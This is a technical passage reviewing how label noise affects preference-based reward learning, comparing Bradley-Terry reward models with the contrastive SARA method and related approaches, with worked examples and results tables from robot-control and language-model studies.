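which is 2.20 at 10 percent error, 1.39 at 20 percent and 0.41 at 40 percent. Without any flips the fitted gap would grow for as long as training continued, so some noise can actually keep the model from becoming overconfident. The cap applies only to pairs fitted alone. A joint fit to three segments at 20 percent error puts neighbours 0.97 apart and the ends 1.94 apart.

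### When the order does not survive

Uniform noise preserves the order of two segments that labellers compare directly. It also preserves the whole ranking if labellers compare every pair of segments equally often. A Bradley-Terry fit then ranks segments by their number of wins, and flipped labels shrink all the expected gaps between those numbers by the same factor. If labellers compare only some pairs, noise can reverse the order of two segments even with unlimited labels.

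Let segments A, B, M and Z have true rewards of 5, 4, 2 and 0, and suppose people compare only A with Z, B with M, and M with Z. With no flipped labels, the fit recovers all four rewards. With 20 percent of labels flipped, the fit puts A 1.36 above Z. It puts B 0.99 above M and M 0.99 above Z, so B is 1.98 above Z. B outranks A because the flips shrink the one large gap between A and Z more than the two smaller gaps between B and Z. More labels on the same three pairs make the wrong ranking more certain.

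Preference datasets for robot control are sparse in this way. A set of 100 pairs contains up to 200 segments, which could form 19,900 pairs, so nearly all the rankings must come from indirect evidence. A neural network also shares information between similar segments, which this small example leaves out, so it is hard to know how often such reversals happen in practice.

### Few labels and flexible networks

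Unlimited labels would at least average out the randomness of the flips. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), which trains policies from comparisons of outcomes, gives a short proof of why this takes so many labels. Independent flips with probability $\varepsilon$ multiply the average update by $1-2\varepsilon$ but do not reduce the variance of each label's contribution.

The scatter of an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so making up for the weaker signal takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, reach the same factor in a formal bound. They correct the DPO loss for a known error rate and prove, for policies with $d$ parameters in a log-linear form, that the error after $n$ labels is at most proportional to

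$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

As a rule of thumb, 100 labels are worth about 64 clean ones if 10 percent are wrong, 36 if 20 percent are wrong, and only 4 if 40 percent are wrong. Rajaram and colleagues flipped labels at these rates in sets of 100 to 500 pairs.

Wrong labels most harm what the model learns about rare but important details. Suppose a brief stumble is the only difference between the clips in just nine of the labelled pairs, and the labeller always prefers the clip without it. If 40 percent of all labels are then flipped at random, there is a 27 percent chance that most of the nine labels will favour stumbling. With 91 such pairs the chance is about 3 percent, and with 901 it is less than one in a billion.

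A flexible network with far more weights than labels can often fit every label, including the wrong ones. Lee and colleagues, for example, used reward networks with three layers of 256 units, which have more than 100,000 weights, and trained them on as few as 500 labels. If each pair has only one label, no correct label offsets a wrong one, and the loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows in the wrong direction. The network then makes confident errors that spread to similar behaviour elsewhere in the data, whereas with unlimited labels the reward gaps shrink in an orderly way.

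The effect of wrong labels depends on when training stops, because deep networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual mistakes. *RIME* (2024), a method that filters out suspicious labels, relies on that tendency. It also shows that if the learned reward is off by $\delta$ per step on average, the estimated long-run value of an action under the policy is off by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ on average, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that limit is 100 times the error per step. The value error reaches the limit only if the reward errors all have the same sign, because errors of opposite sign partly cancel.

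### Simulated labellers in robot control

Lee and colleagues tested in 2021 how much wrong labels hurt in practice. Their simulated labellers have one flaw at a time. The perfect labeller always picks the segment with the higher total. The other five behave as follows:

- The random labeller chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta = 1$.
- The mistaken labeller flips 10 percent of its answers.
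- The short-sighted labeller discounts earlier steps by a factor of 0.9 each, so the first half of a 50-step clip counts for only about 7 percent of the total weight.
- The skipping labeller refuses to answer when both segments are poor.
- The neutral labeller answers "equal" when the totals are close.

The threshold for skipping and neutral answers is a tenth of the reward the current policy typically collects over a clip of the same length, so it rises as the agent improves.

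They tested two online algorithms with Bradley-Terry reward models on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. PrefPPO, an updated version of the method of Christiano and colleagues, learns only from recent experience. PEBBLE reuses old experience and recalculates all its rewards whenever the reward model changes. It also starts by exploring without any reward, so that people have varied behaviour to compare. PEBBLE did better on most tasks, but both algorithms often performed poorly with the mistaken and random labellers. Neutral and skipped answers didn't have this effect, and on the four-legged robot they worked better than perfect labels.

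The gradient suggests why. A skipped pair adds nothing to it. A neutral label contributes with weight $|\text{sigmoid}(D) - 0.5|$, which is always below 0.5 and is zero when the totals match. But a perfect labeller who picks a winner in every near-tie pushes the model to exaggerate trivial differences.

*B-Pref* presents these results as graphs, but *RIME* gives numbers for PEBBLE with most of the same labellers. Scores on the walking tasks are out of roughly 1,000, and scores on the robot-arm tasks are the percentage of successes. Each score is an average over five runs.

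| Task and labels | Perfect | Neutral | Skipping | Short-sighted | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, 500 | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| Four-legged robot, 2,000 | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| Button press, 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 22% | 18% |
| Hammer, 20,000 | 37% | 53% | 55% | 48% | 37% | 20% | 16% |

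Flipping 10 percent of the labels cut the four-legged robot's score by more than half, while the score on the button task held up at 10 percent and collapsed at 20. On the walker, the short-sighted labeller lowered the score about as much as flipping 10 percent of the labels did, even though its errors follow a pattern. The runs varied widely, especially on the hammer task, where the standard deviation with perfect labels was 45 percentage points, so the differences in that row may be largely chance.

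Other runs of PEBBLE show a similar contrast, but only on some tasks. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) reports scores as a fraction of the agent's score with the true reward. In one set of runs with 2,000 labels, PEBBLE scored 0.94 with perfect labels, 0.55 with 10 percent mistakes and 0.56 with the random labeller, but 1.1 with neutral answers and 1.0 with skipping. But on a running task called Cheetah, with 1,000 labels, mistakes lowered the score only from 0.87 to 0.82.

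Lost information alone probably does not explain the worst results. By the rule of thumb, 10,000 labels with 20 percent errors should carry about as much information as 3,600 clean ones. Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022), in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested PEBBLE on the button task with perfect labels. Cutting the number of labels from 10,000 to 2,500 lowered its score from 0.66 to 0.37, which is still more than half the original score. In the *RIME* runs, 20 percent errors left only about a fifth of the successes. This comparison is rough because the two sets of runs used different measures and had different starting levels.

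The effect of doubling the number of labels supports the same conclusion. With a 20 percent error rate, doubling raised the walker's score from 490 to 656, but raised success on the button task only from 22 to 26 percent. Memorised labelling errors could explain this, and so could the online loop, in which a flawed reward model trains a policy whose poor behaviour then supplies the next clips for comparison. Lee and colleagues also tried softening the labels from 1 and 0 to 0.95 and 0.05, to discourage the network from fitting each one exactly, but this helped only marginally.

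### Hundreds of thousands of comparisons

Wrong labels appear to do much less harm in large language datasets. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied how the benefit of a reward model grows with the number of comparisons, $M$. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the human and compared pairs of chatbot answers. Smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, were trained on its choices. Each small model then selected the answer it scored highest from up to 8,192 new answers to a prompt, and the large model scored that answer.

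As the number of comparisons $M$ grew from 600 to 300,000, the best score each model achieved rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. Aouad and colleagues then repeated the experiment with noisy labels, using the two smaller sizes of reward model. Noise changed 33.6 percent of the 300,000 labels, but the same trend appeared. The fit was looser, and for the smallest reward model the curve explained 95.1 percent of the variation, down from 99.2 percent. Aouad and colleagues suggest that the trend needs larger samples to emerge clearly when labels are noisy.

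A good fit shows that the curve kept its shape, but not how much lower the noisy curve lay, so the result does not mean that a third of the labels can be wrong without harming the model. The shape helps to explain why noise matters less at this scale. If the errors had been uniform, 300,000 labels at that error rate would be about as informative as 32,000 clean ones. On a curve that follows $\sqrt{\log M}$, each additional label adds less than the one before, so dropping from 300,000 to 32,000 loses only about a third of the improvement between 600 and 300,000.

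The noise was also milder, because Aouad and colleagues drew the noisy labels from the Bradley-Terry formula. Errors therefore fell mainly on near-ties, and the reward model's assumptions were exactly right. Each reward model was also trained for only one pass through the data, which leaves little opportunity to memorise individual labels. PEBBLE's reward model, by contrast, is trained on its labels many times over; *RIME* mentions 150 to 200 passes on the walker.

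*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains language reward models on graded preferences, such as "slightly better", and replaces varying shares of the labels with random ones. Even after five passes over the training data, accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, fell gradually from 84 percent with clean labels as the random share rose. It approached the 50 percent expected from guessing only when every label was random.

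None of these experiments varies the number of labels, the type of noise and the number of passes separately, so they cannot show how much each contributes. All three factors, though, suggest that wrong labels do more harm in SARA's test bed. Aouad and colleagues' smallest set had 600 comparisons, more than any of the human-labelled robot datasets, and the flips that Rajaram and colleagues added were uniform.

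## How does the contrastive method turn similarity into a reward?

SARA starts from the same labelled pairs as a Bradley-Terry model but discards the record of which segments appeared together. It pools the winners of all the comparisons, pools the losers, and trains an encoder to tell the two pools apart. An encoder is a neural network that turns its input into a list of numbers, here called a latent vector. SARA trains it by contrastive learning, which gives items of the same class similar vectors and items of different classes dissimilar ones. The reward for new behaviour is the similarity between its latent vector and the one that represents the winners.

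### The procedure

Rajaram and colleagues build the reward in seven steps:

1. Split every labelled pair. The winner goes into a preferred set and the loser into a non-preferred set. Both segments of a neutral pair go into both sets.
2. Pass each segment through a first transformer and average the output over time, which leaves one vector per segment.
3. Divide each set at random into $k = 2$ subsets, and draw new subsets in every epoch (one pass through the data).
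4. Pass each subset through a second transformer, which combines its segments into one latent vector. This produces two preferred vectors and two non-preferred ones.
5. Adjust both transformers so that vectors of the same class become more similar and vectors of different classes less similar.
6. After training, freeze the encoder and pass the whole preferred set through it without splitting. The output is a single vector, $z_p^*$.
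7. To score a step of new behaviour, encode the trajectory up to that step and compare the result with $z_p^*$.

A transformer updates each item in its input with a weighted mixture of the other items, and it learns how to set the weights. In the first transformer, the items are the time steps of one segment, and a positional encoding (a pattern of numbers added to each step) marks their order. In the second, the items are whole segments, so one segment's contribution can depend on the others in its subset. It has no positional encoding because the segments in a subset have no order.

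Splitting the pairs loses information, because "preferred" now means only that a segment was judged better than the one it was paired with, however weak that one was. Half of the data in hopper-medium-expert is expert behaviour, so two segments drawn at random are both expert a quarter of the time, both weak a quarter of the time, and one of each half of the time. Even a perfect labeller would therefore produce a preferred set that is about one quarter weak behaviour and a non-preferred set that is about one quarter expert. A Bradley-Terry model may be able to infer from the pairings that a weak preferred segment was only better than something weaker, but SARA doesn't use the pairings and relies on the two sets differing as groups.

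Because of the reshuffling in step 3, the encoder gains nothing by memorising particular subsets. With 100 pairs and no neutral labels, each set holds 100 segments, which can be split into two halves of 50 in about $5 \times 10^{28}$ ways. The encoder has to find features that the preferred halves share whichever segments they contain, which is the main reason to expect some resistance to wrong labels. But it could still memorise the class of each individual segment.

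The method relies on the second transformer accepting sets of any size. In the example above, the transformer trains on subsets of 50, then encodes the full preferred set of 100 to produce $z_p^*$, and finally encodes single trajectories, as sets of one, to produce rewards. The loss never includes a set of one, so it does not directly control how single trajectories are encoded. In practice, the encoder still seems to separate preferred from non-preferred behaviour. When Rajaram and colleagues plotted the vectors of individual segments from hopper-medium-replay, most of the preferred and non-preferred ones formed separate clusters. These segments came from the training set, though, so the plot does not show how well the separation carries over to new behaviour.

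Both transformers are small, with one layer, four attention heads (sets of mixing weights that work in parallel) and an internal width of 256. The final latent vector contains 16 numbers. Two standard layers of this size together have about 800,000 weights, so SARA, like most Bradley-Terry reward networks, has far more weights than labels. Training runs for 4,000 epochs on most datasets, 2,000 on hopper-medium-expert and 10,000 on walker2d-medium-replay, and usually takes less than half an hour on one GPU. The other settings are the same for every dataset, even though a step of kitchen data contains five times as many numbers as a step of hopper data.

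### The loss

The loss in step 5 comes from SimCLR, a 2020 method for learning to represent images without labels. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains an encoder to give both copies similar vectors. SARA uses two random halves of the same set instead of two altered copies.

Both methods measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

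$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert},$$

where $a \cdot b$ is the dot product and $\lVert a \rVert$ is the length of $a$. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The lengths of the vectors make no difference.

Call the two preferred vectors $z_{p,1}$ and $z_{p,2}$, and the two non-preferred ones $z_{n,1}$ and $z_{n,2}$. The loss for $z_{p,1}$ is

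$$\ell(z_{p,1}) = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(z_{p,1},\, z_{p,2})/\tau}}{e^{\cos(z_{p,1},\, z_{p,2})/\tau} + e^{\cos(z_{p,1},\, z_{n,1})/\tau} + e^{\cos(z_{p,1},\, z_{n,2})/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a positive constant called the temperature. The other three vectors have losses of the same form, and training lowers the average of the four.

We can read the fraction as the probability of picking the right partner for $z_{p,1}$ out of three candidates. An encoder that does not separate the sets gives all the cosines the same value, so the fraction is one third and the loss is $\ln 3 = 1.10$. Suppose training raises the cosine within a class to 0.9 and lowers the cosines between classes to −0.5. At a temperature of 0.5, the right partner contributes $e^{1.8} = 6.05$ and each wrong one contributes $e^{-1} = 0.37$. The fraction becomes $6.05/6.79 = 0.89$ and the loss falls to 0.115.

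Rajaram and colleagues used a lower temperature of 0.1, which magnifies differences between cosines. At that setting, the same cosines give a loss of about two millionths. A gap of 0.28 between the within-class and between-class cosines reduces the loss to 0.115, whereas a temperature of 0.5 requires a gap of 1.4. A low temperature therefore makes the loss sensitive to small separations between the classes, but moving them further apart after that barely changes it.

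This loss is closely related to the one it replaces. If there were only one non-preferred vector, the fraction would be

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{within-class cosine} \,-\, \text{between-class cosine})/\tau}},$$

which is the logistic function of the Bradley-Terry model, with a difference in cosines where the difference in total reward used to be. SARA keeps the shape of the standard loss and changes what goes into it. One wrong label in a Bradley-Terry model reverses the target for a whole comparison, while in SARA it puts two segments into the wrong sets and leaves the target for those sets unchanged.

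### The reward and its dependence on history

Write $\sigma_t$ for the trajectory up to and including step $t$, and $\mathcal{E}$ for the frozen encoder. The similarity reward is

$$r_t = \cos(z_t, z_p^*), \qquad z_t = \mathcal{E}(\sigma_t).$$

The same state and action can earn different rewards depending on what came before. The first transformer averages over time, so after 60 steps a single new step makes up only one sixtieth of the average. If a hopper moves well for 50 steps and then flails for 10, five sixths of the average still comes from the good stretch, although attention can let the flailing affect how the earlier steps are encoded. The reward may therefore react slowly to a mistake and stay low for a while after the robot has recovered.

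SARA's rewards depend on history, which fits imperfectly with IQL, whose function $Q(s,a)$ takes only the current state and action. If the same state and action receive different rewards on different occasions, IQL can only learn an average. The Preference Transformer's rewards also depend on history, so they have the same mismatch.

The encoder also trains on segments of at most 100 steps, while a hopper episode can last 1,000. Late in an episode, it must either process a much longer history than it did in training or use only a recent part. Rajaram and colleagues tried two changes to make training more like the way they later use the encoder. Restricting each step to information from earlier steps, as is necessary when the future is unknown, made no difference or slightly worsened the resulting policies. Training on random stretches of 10 to 100 steps slightly reduced the variation between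 runs on hopper-medium-replay but generally left the final performance unchanged.

### A bounded reward for resemblance

The cosine always lies between −1 and 1, whereas a Bradley-Terry network's rewards are unbounded and can become extreme when its predictions about a few segments become confident. Before running IQL, Rajaram and colleagues rescale SARA's rewards with Kim and colleagues' normalisation for the Preference Transformer, so the rewards used to train the policy can lie in a different range.

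A drawback of a bounded similarity reward is that it measures how closely behaviour resembles good examples rather than how good the behaviour is. A hopper that moved faster than anything in the preferred set could earn less than a typical member of the set because it looked unusual. A Bradley-Terry model that had learned to reward speed might score the faster hopper higher. This difference matters less in offline learning, where the policy stays close to recorded behaviour, than it would for an agent free to discover new behaviour.

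The zero point of the scale also has no meaning for the task. This matters because a hopper stops collecting rewards when it falls. If ordinary hopping has a cosine of 0.2 with $z_p^*$, staying upright adds to the return, but if the cosine is −0.2, every further step lowers the return and an early fall gives a higher one. The contrastive loss depends on differences between cosines, so it does not determine whether the cosine for ordinary hopping is positive or negative. Bradley-Terry rewards have the same weakness.

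Once $z_p^*$ is frozen, the similarity rewards over a trajectory add up to one number, so they rank trajectories transitively. That is, if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. Rajaram and colleagues therefore seem to concede too much when they list as a limitation that SARA, unlike Bradley-Terry, does not guarantee transitive preferences. SARA does drop the assumption that the labellers' choices came from such a ranking.

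### Unpaired examples and other algorithms

SARA starts by breaking up the pairs, so it does not need paired data. Someone could pick a few good recordings from a large collection and treat some of the rest as non-preferred, and the two sets could have different sizes. SARA outputs one number per step, so any algorithm that accepts a reward can use it, online or offline, alone or added to an existing reward.

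Rajaram and colleagues demonstrated both properties on Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm that has to reach a target. In their example, an engineer wanted the arm to move only counterclockwise, perhaps to avoid an obstacle. The preferred set contained counterclockwise movements to a large, easy target. The non-preferred set came from a policy trained only to reach targets. That policy turned whichever way was shorter, so many of its movements were also counterclockwise and closely resembled the preferred ones.

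They then trained a new policy online with the DDPG algorithm, on a small target that the preferred set did not include. With the task reward alone, the arm took the short clockwise route. When they added the similarity reward, it took the longer counterclockwise route and earned somewhat less task reward. The encoder had evidently learned the direction of movement, although no one had specified that direction mattered. Rajaram and colleagues call this a toy experiment, and they chose its examples to express one simple rule. They also kept the vector $z_p^*$ fixed during training, and they leave to future work the case where new labels keep arriving, as in the loop Christiano and colleagues used.

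They also tried transferring preferences from one robot to another. To make the hopper's segments look like data from the two-legged walker, they copied the joint angles, joint velocities and torques of the hopper's one leg to both of the walker's legs. They trained SARA on these altered segments with the labels from hopper-medium-replay and used it to compute rewards for walker2d-medium-replay. The resulting policy scored only a few points below one that used preferences about the walker itself. That is surprising because a good walker does not move both legs in unison. However, learning a good policy from walker2d-medium-replay may not require a very accurate reward, since even the plain reward model of Kim and colleagues did well there. Shuffling the hopper labels would show how much the preferences contributed.

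### Weighting the two sets

The reward above uses only the preferred set. Rajaram and colleagues originally defined a more general one that also encodes the whole non-preferred set, as $z_n^*$, and subtracts the similarity to it:

$$r_t = \alpha \cos(z_t, z_p^*) - \beta \cos(z_t, z_n^*),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights of zero or more. They compared four settings on hopper-medium-replay, using the human labels without added errors and eight runs per setting.

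| Weight on preferred set ($\alpha$) | Weight on non-preferred set ($\beta$) | Average normalised return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 84.68 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 84.22 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 83.96 | 4.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 83.90 | 3.3 |

The returns differ by less than one point, well within the variation of the results. Even a reward based only on dissimilarity from the non-preferred set worked about as well as the default. The test is informative because a bad reward shows up on this dataset, as the plain reward model's did.

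The geometry of the loss offers an explanation. With two classes, the loss is lowest when the preferred and non-preferred vectors point in exactly opposite directions. If training gets close to that, then $z_n^* \approx -z_p^*$, and the general reward reduces to

$$r_t \approx (\alpha + \beta)\cos(z_t, z_p^*).$$

The four settings would then be the same reward multiplied by 1 or 1.5, and this scaling does not change which policy is best. If so, the test provides little evidence about how the weights would matter when the two vectors are not opposite. The vectors could fail to be opposite if many segments appeared in both sets, or if wrong labels made the sets more alike.

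### Other methods called contrastive

Several other preference methods are also called "contrastive", but they compare different things, and most do not produce a reward. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) and *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) train a policy directly. *Learning to Discern* (Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) selects good demonstrations for a robot to imitate. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) chooses pairs that people will find easier to judge.

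| Method | What it contrasts | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| SARA | Random halves of the preferred and non-preferred sets | A reward for every step |
| Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) | The two segments of a pair, by how probable the policy makes their actions | A policy |
| DPPO | A policy's agreement with trajectories that a trained predictor prefers or rejects | A policy |
| Learning to Discern (L2D) | Segments from demonstrations of different quality | A quality score for filtering demonstrations |
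| CLARIFY | Segments from clear and unclear comparisons | Distances for choosing which pairs to label |

In CPL, Hejna and colleagues assume that people judge segments by regret rather than total reward. Regret is how far a segment falls short of what the best policy would have done. If a robot earns a reward only on reaching a goal, two segments that both stop short have the same total, but the one that moved towards the goal has less regret. Regret would also explain why a labeller might prefer a hand that does the difficult turning of a pen over one that holds a pen already in place.

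The assumption makes a reward model unnecessary. In a version of reinforcement learning that also pays the policy for keeping its actions varied, the shortfall of an action is proportional to its log-probability under the best policy. CPL can therefore score a segment by

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\alpha$ is here a constant that sets how strongly variety counts. CPL puts these scores into the logistic formula and trains the policy to make the preferred segment's actions more probable than the rejected one's. It still compares the two segments of each pair, so a wrong label pushes on the difference in scores exactly as it pushes on the difference in rewards in a Bradley-Terry model.

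DPPO also depends on the pairings, though this is less obvious. Rajaram and colleagues describe it as fitting a Bradley-Terry predictor to the human labels, using the predictor to infer preferences for the whole offline dataset, and then training the policy to agree with the inferred winners. Wrong labels can affect the policy through the predictor. Like CPL, DPPO outputs a policy, so an experimenter cannot use the output as a reward in another learning algorithm or add it to a known task reward.

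L2D is closer to SARA because it contrasts groups of different quality. Its encoder receives three segments at a time, two from different demonstrations of the same quality and one from a demonstration of another quality. Training moves the first two closer together than either is to the third. Some stages of a task look alike however skilled the operator is, so Kuhar and colleagues also train the encoder to give similar vectors to the final moments of any two demonstrations. A second network then learns a quality score from pairwise rankings, and the best demonstrations become training data for imitation. For comparison, they built a simpler filter that replaces the score with the cosine similarity between segments. This measure is nearly the same as SARA's, but the filter uses it to select demonstrations rather than to reward individual steps.

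OPPO, another closely related method, learns a trajectory encoder together with one "optimal" latent vector, much like $z_p^*$. It then trains a policy that takes latent vectors as input, rather than turning the distance to the optimal vector into a reward.

CLARIFY treats neutral answers in almost the opposite way to SARA. SARA puts both segments of a neutral pair into both sets, where they do little to distinguish the classes. CLARIFY uses a neutral answer as evidence that the two segments are alike, and trains its encoder to place them close together while moving the segments of clear comparisons apart. A second loss takes two labelled pairs and draws the two winners together and the two losers together, while separating each winner from the other pair's loser. This resembles SARA's objective, but applies to individual segments instead of sets.

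The distances then help choose the next pairs for people to label, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model learns the reward. In a test with human labellers on a simulated walking task, people could pick a winner in 63 percent of CLARIFY's pairs, against 53 percent for OPRL, a method that selects pairs on which several reward models disagree. Their choices matched the true reward 87 percent of the time with CLARIFY and 67 percent with OPRL. The test had only three runs of 100 labels each, but it suggests that choosing better pairs can prevent many of the labels that contradict the true reward. Mu and colleagues avoided the D4RL datasets because policies trained on them can score well even with a wrong reward. This concern also applies to SARA's offline experiments.

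In work on language models, "contrastive reward" usually means a simpler calculation, in which a reward model scores a new answer and the method subtracts the average score of a baseline model's answers to the same prompt. If the new answer scores 3.0 and the baseline answers average 2.4, the contrastive reward is 0.6. The subtraction corrects for prompts on which every answer scores high or low. The method needs an existing reward model, typically a Bradley-Terry one, so wrong labels in that model's training data can still affect both scores.

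## Why might dropping the pairings help against wrong labels?

Pooling the winners could protect a reward from wrong labels because a few misplaced segments barely change what a large group has in common. But a Bradley-Terry model also recovers the right order from uniformly flipped labels in the ideal case, and pooling discards the record of which segments were compared. Any advantage for SARA must therefore come from how the methods behave with few labels and long training, and the evidence for that is suggestive but incomplete.

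### Order consistency

Rajaram and colleagues justify dropping the pairings with a theory by Sun and colleagues about reward models for chatbots. One way to improve a chatbot is to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. A reward model can do this job without recovering the true reward $r$. The learned reward $\hat r$ only has to satisfy

$$(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2)(r_1 - r_2) > 0$$

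for any two items 1 and 2, which means that it ranks them in the same order as the true reward. Sun and colleagues call this *order consistency*. If three answers have true rewards of 9, 4 and 0, learned rewards of 3, 2 and 0 are just as good for picking the best one.

A Bradley-Terry model aims for the right order by comparing the scores of two items. Sun and colleagues propose an ordinary classifier that looks at one item at a time. It takes every winner as an example of one class and every loser as an example of the other, and learns

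$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \text{average over opponents } j \text{ of } P(i \succ j).$$

The log-odds of winning, $\ln\big(P/(1-P)\big)$, then serve as the reward.

Ranking items by their chance of winning puts them in the right order if they all face opponents from the same pool, because a better item has a higher chance against each opponent and therefore on average. If every label has the same chance of being flipped, and that chance is below 50 percent, the order stays the same, as it does for two segments that people compare directly.

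Sun and colleagues also prove that a model whose rankings match the labels closely enough must mostly match the true order. This guarantee weakens quickly as the labels get worse. If a share $w$ of the labels is wrong, no model can be expected to match more than $1-w$ of new labels, so their bound guarantees an agreement with the true order of at most $1 - 4\sqrt{w}$. That is 60 percent when 1 percent of the labels are wrong, and zero when 6.25 percent are wrong. The guarantee is therefore too weak to support classifiers at the error rates that matter here, and the evidence for them comes from experiments.

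### Classifiers against Bradley-Terry models

Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experiments. Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and a fine-tuned version of each wrote the answers. The prompts came mainly from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. Simulated annotators with error rates from 5 to 38 percent compared the answers, and each reward model in this test trained on 40,000 comparisons. The reward model then chose the best of 500 new answers to each test prompt, and the large reward model behind the simulated annotators scored its choice.

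They compared a Bradley-Terry network, a classifier with the same kind of network, and a classifier built from decision trees. As the error rate rose, the classifiers lost less performance than the Bradley-Terry model, but the Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than about 10 percent of the labels were wrong. With a fairly error-prone annotator ($\beta = 1$), the classifiers did better at every training set size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

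The annotators' errors matched the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions exactly. Sun and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the model converges to the true reward, up to a constant, as the number of comparisons grows. Its weaker results at high error rates must therefore come from limited data or from how it was trained. Sun and colleagues used the same default settings in every run, so tuning each method separately might narrow the gap.

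The 10 percent threshold may not apply to robot control, where Rajaram and colleagues flipped labels uniformly and had at most 500 pairs. A comparison with a plain classifier would be the most direct test of whether the result transfers, but they did not include one among their baselines.

### From ranking answers to rewarding every step

Getting the order right is enough when the agent makes a single choice, but a robot collects rewards over many steps. Suppose the learned reward is the square root of the true one. One route earns true rewards of 4 and 4, and another earns 9 and 0. The second route is better, with a total of 9 against 8, but the learned rewards add up to 4 for the first and 3 for the second. The learned reward gives the worse route a higher total even though it ranks every step correctly. Sun and colleagues limit their argument to settings such as picking the best of several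 samples, where this problem does not arise.

SARA also departs from the theory in how it computes the reward. Rajaram and colleagues propose the following probability that a trajectory with latent vector $z_t$ is preferred:

$$P(\text{preferred} \mid z_t) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\left[\cos(z_t, z_p^*) - \cos(z_t, z_n^*)\right]\right)}.$$

The two cosines differ by at most 2, so this probability lies between 0.12 and 0.88. Training never fits this probability to the labels, because the contrastive loss compares only whole subsets.

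The reward then drops the second cosine, which can change how trajectories rank unless the two class vectors are exactly opposite. For example, a trajectory with cosines of 0.8 to the preferred vector and 0.7 to the non-preferred one gets a higher reward than one with cosines of 0.6 and 0, even though the formula gives it a lower probability of being preferred. The comparison of weights on hopper-medium-replay does not show whether this matters when labels are wrong, because it was run without added label errors.

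### An illustration with averages

A simple case shows why pooling might help. It leaves out SARA's transformers and represents each set by the plain average of its latent vectors. Suppose the truly better segments have the average vector $\mu$, the truly worse ones have the average $-\mu$, and a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped at random. The preferred set then has the average

$$(1-\varepsilon)\mu + \varepsilon(-\mu) = (1-2\varepsilon)\mu.$$

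Even if 40 percent of the labels are wrong, the average becomes shorter but keeps its direction. The cosine doesn't depend on length, so every similarity reward stays the same.

This result requires the two averages to be opposite. Suppose instead that all segments share a component $m$, such as an upright torso, and the two groups have averages $m + d$ and $m - d$. Flips change the preferred average to $m + (1-2\varepsilon)d$, which points more towards the shared component $m$.

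The tilt can reverse rankings. For example, if $m = (1, 0)$ and $d = (0, 1)$, a good behaviour at $(0.6, 0.8)$ and a nondescript one at $(1, 0)$ have cosines of 0.99 and 0.71 with the preferred average when the labels are correct. With 40 percent of labels flipped, the cosines are 0.75 and 0.98, so the nondescript behaviour gets the higher reward.

Subtracting the similarity to the non-preferred examples removes this problem, because the shared component cancels. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, prove this for a classifier that scores an item by its average similarity to the positive examples minus its average similarity to the negative ones, when there are equally many of each. Uniform flips only multiply every score by $1-2\varepsilon$. SARA's reward omits the subtraction, so it depends on the contrastive loss to make the two vectors roughly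 opposite.

The protection is weaker with few segments, even when the averages are opposite. Wrong labels shorten an average but leave its random scatter the same, so its direction becomes less reliable. The last column below assumes 100 segments, latent vectors of 16 numbers (as in SARA), a true average of length 1, and scatter with a standard deviation of 1 in each number.

| Labels flipped | Length, opposite averages | Tilt in the $m$, $d$ example | Typical cosine with the true direction, 100 segments |
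|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0° | 0.93 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 6° | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 14° | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 34° | 0.46 |

In this example, the direction stays fairly accurate with up to 20 percent wrong labels, then becomes much less accurate. With 500 segments, the cosine at 40 percent would be about 0.76.

A Bradley-Terry model also keeps the order under uniform flips if people compare every pair of segments equally often and the model is flexible enough. The illustration therefore explains why SARA might tolerate wrong labels, but not why it should tolerate them better than a Bradley-Terry model does.

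Very simple models are an exception. On a three-point dataset designed to expose the problem, van Rooyen and colleagues found that a linear classifier with the standard hinge loss had an average error rate of 15 percent when they flipped 10 percent of the labels, and 42 percent when they flipped 40 percent. The averaging classifier made no errors at either flip rate. The underlying theorem also covers the logistic loss, so it applies to a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of features. A sufficiently flexible model avoids the failure with unlimited data, and reward networks with hundreds of thousands of weights are certainly flexible.

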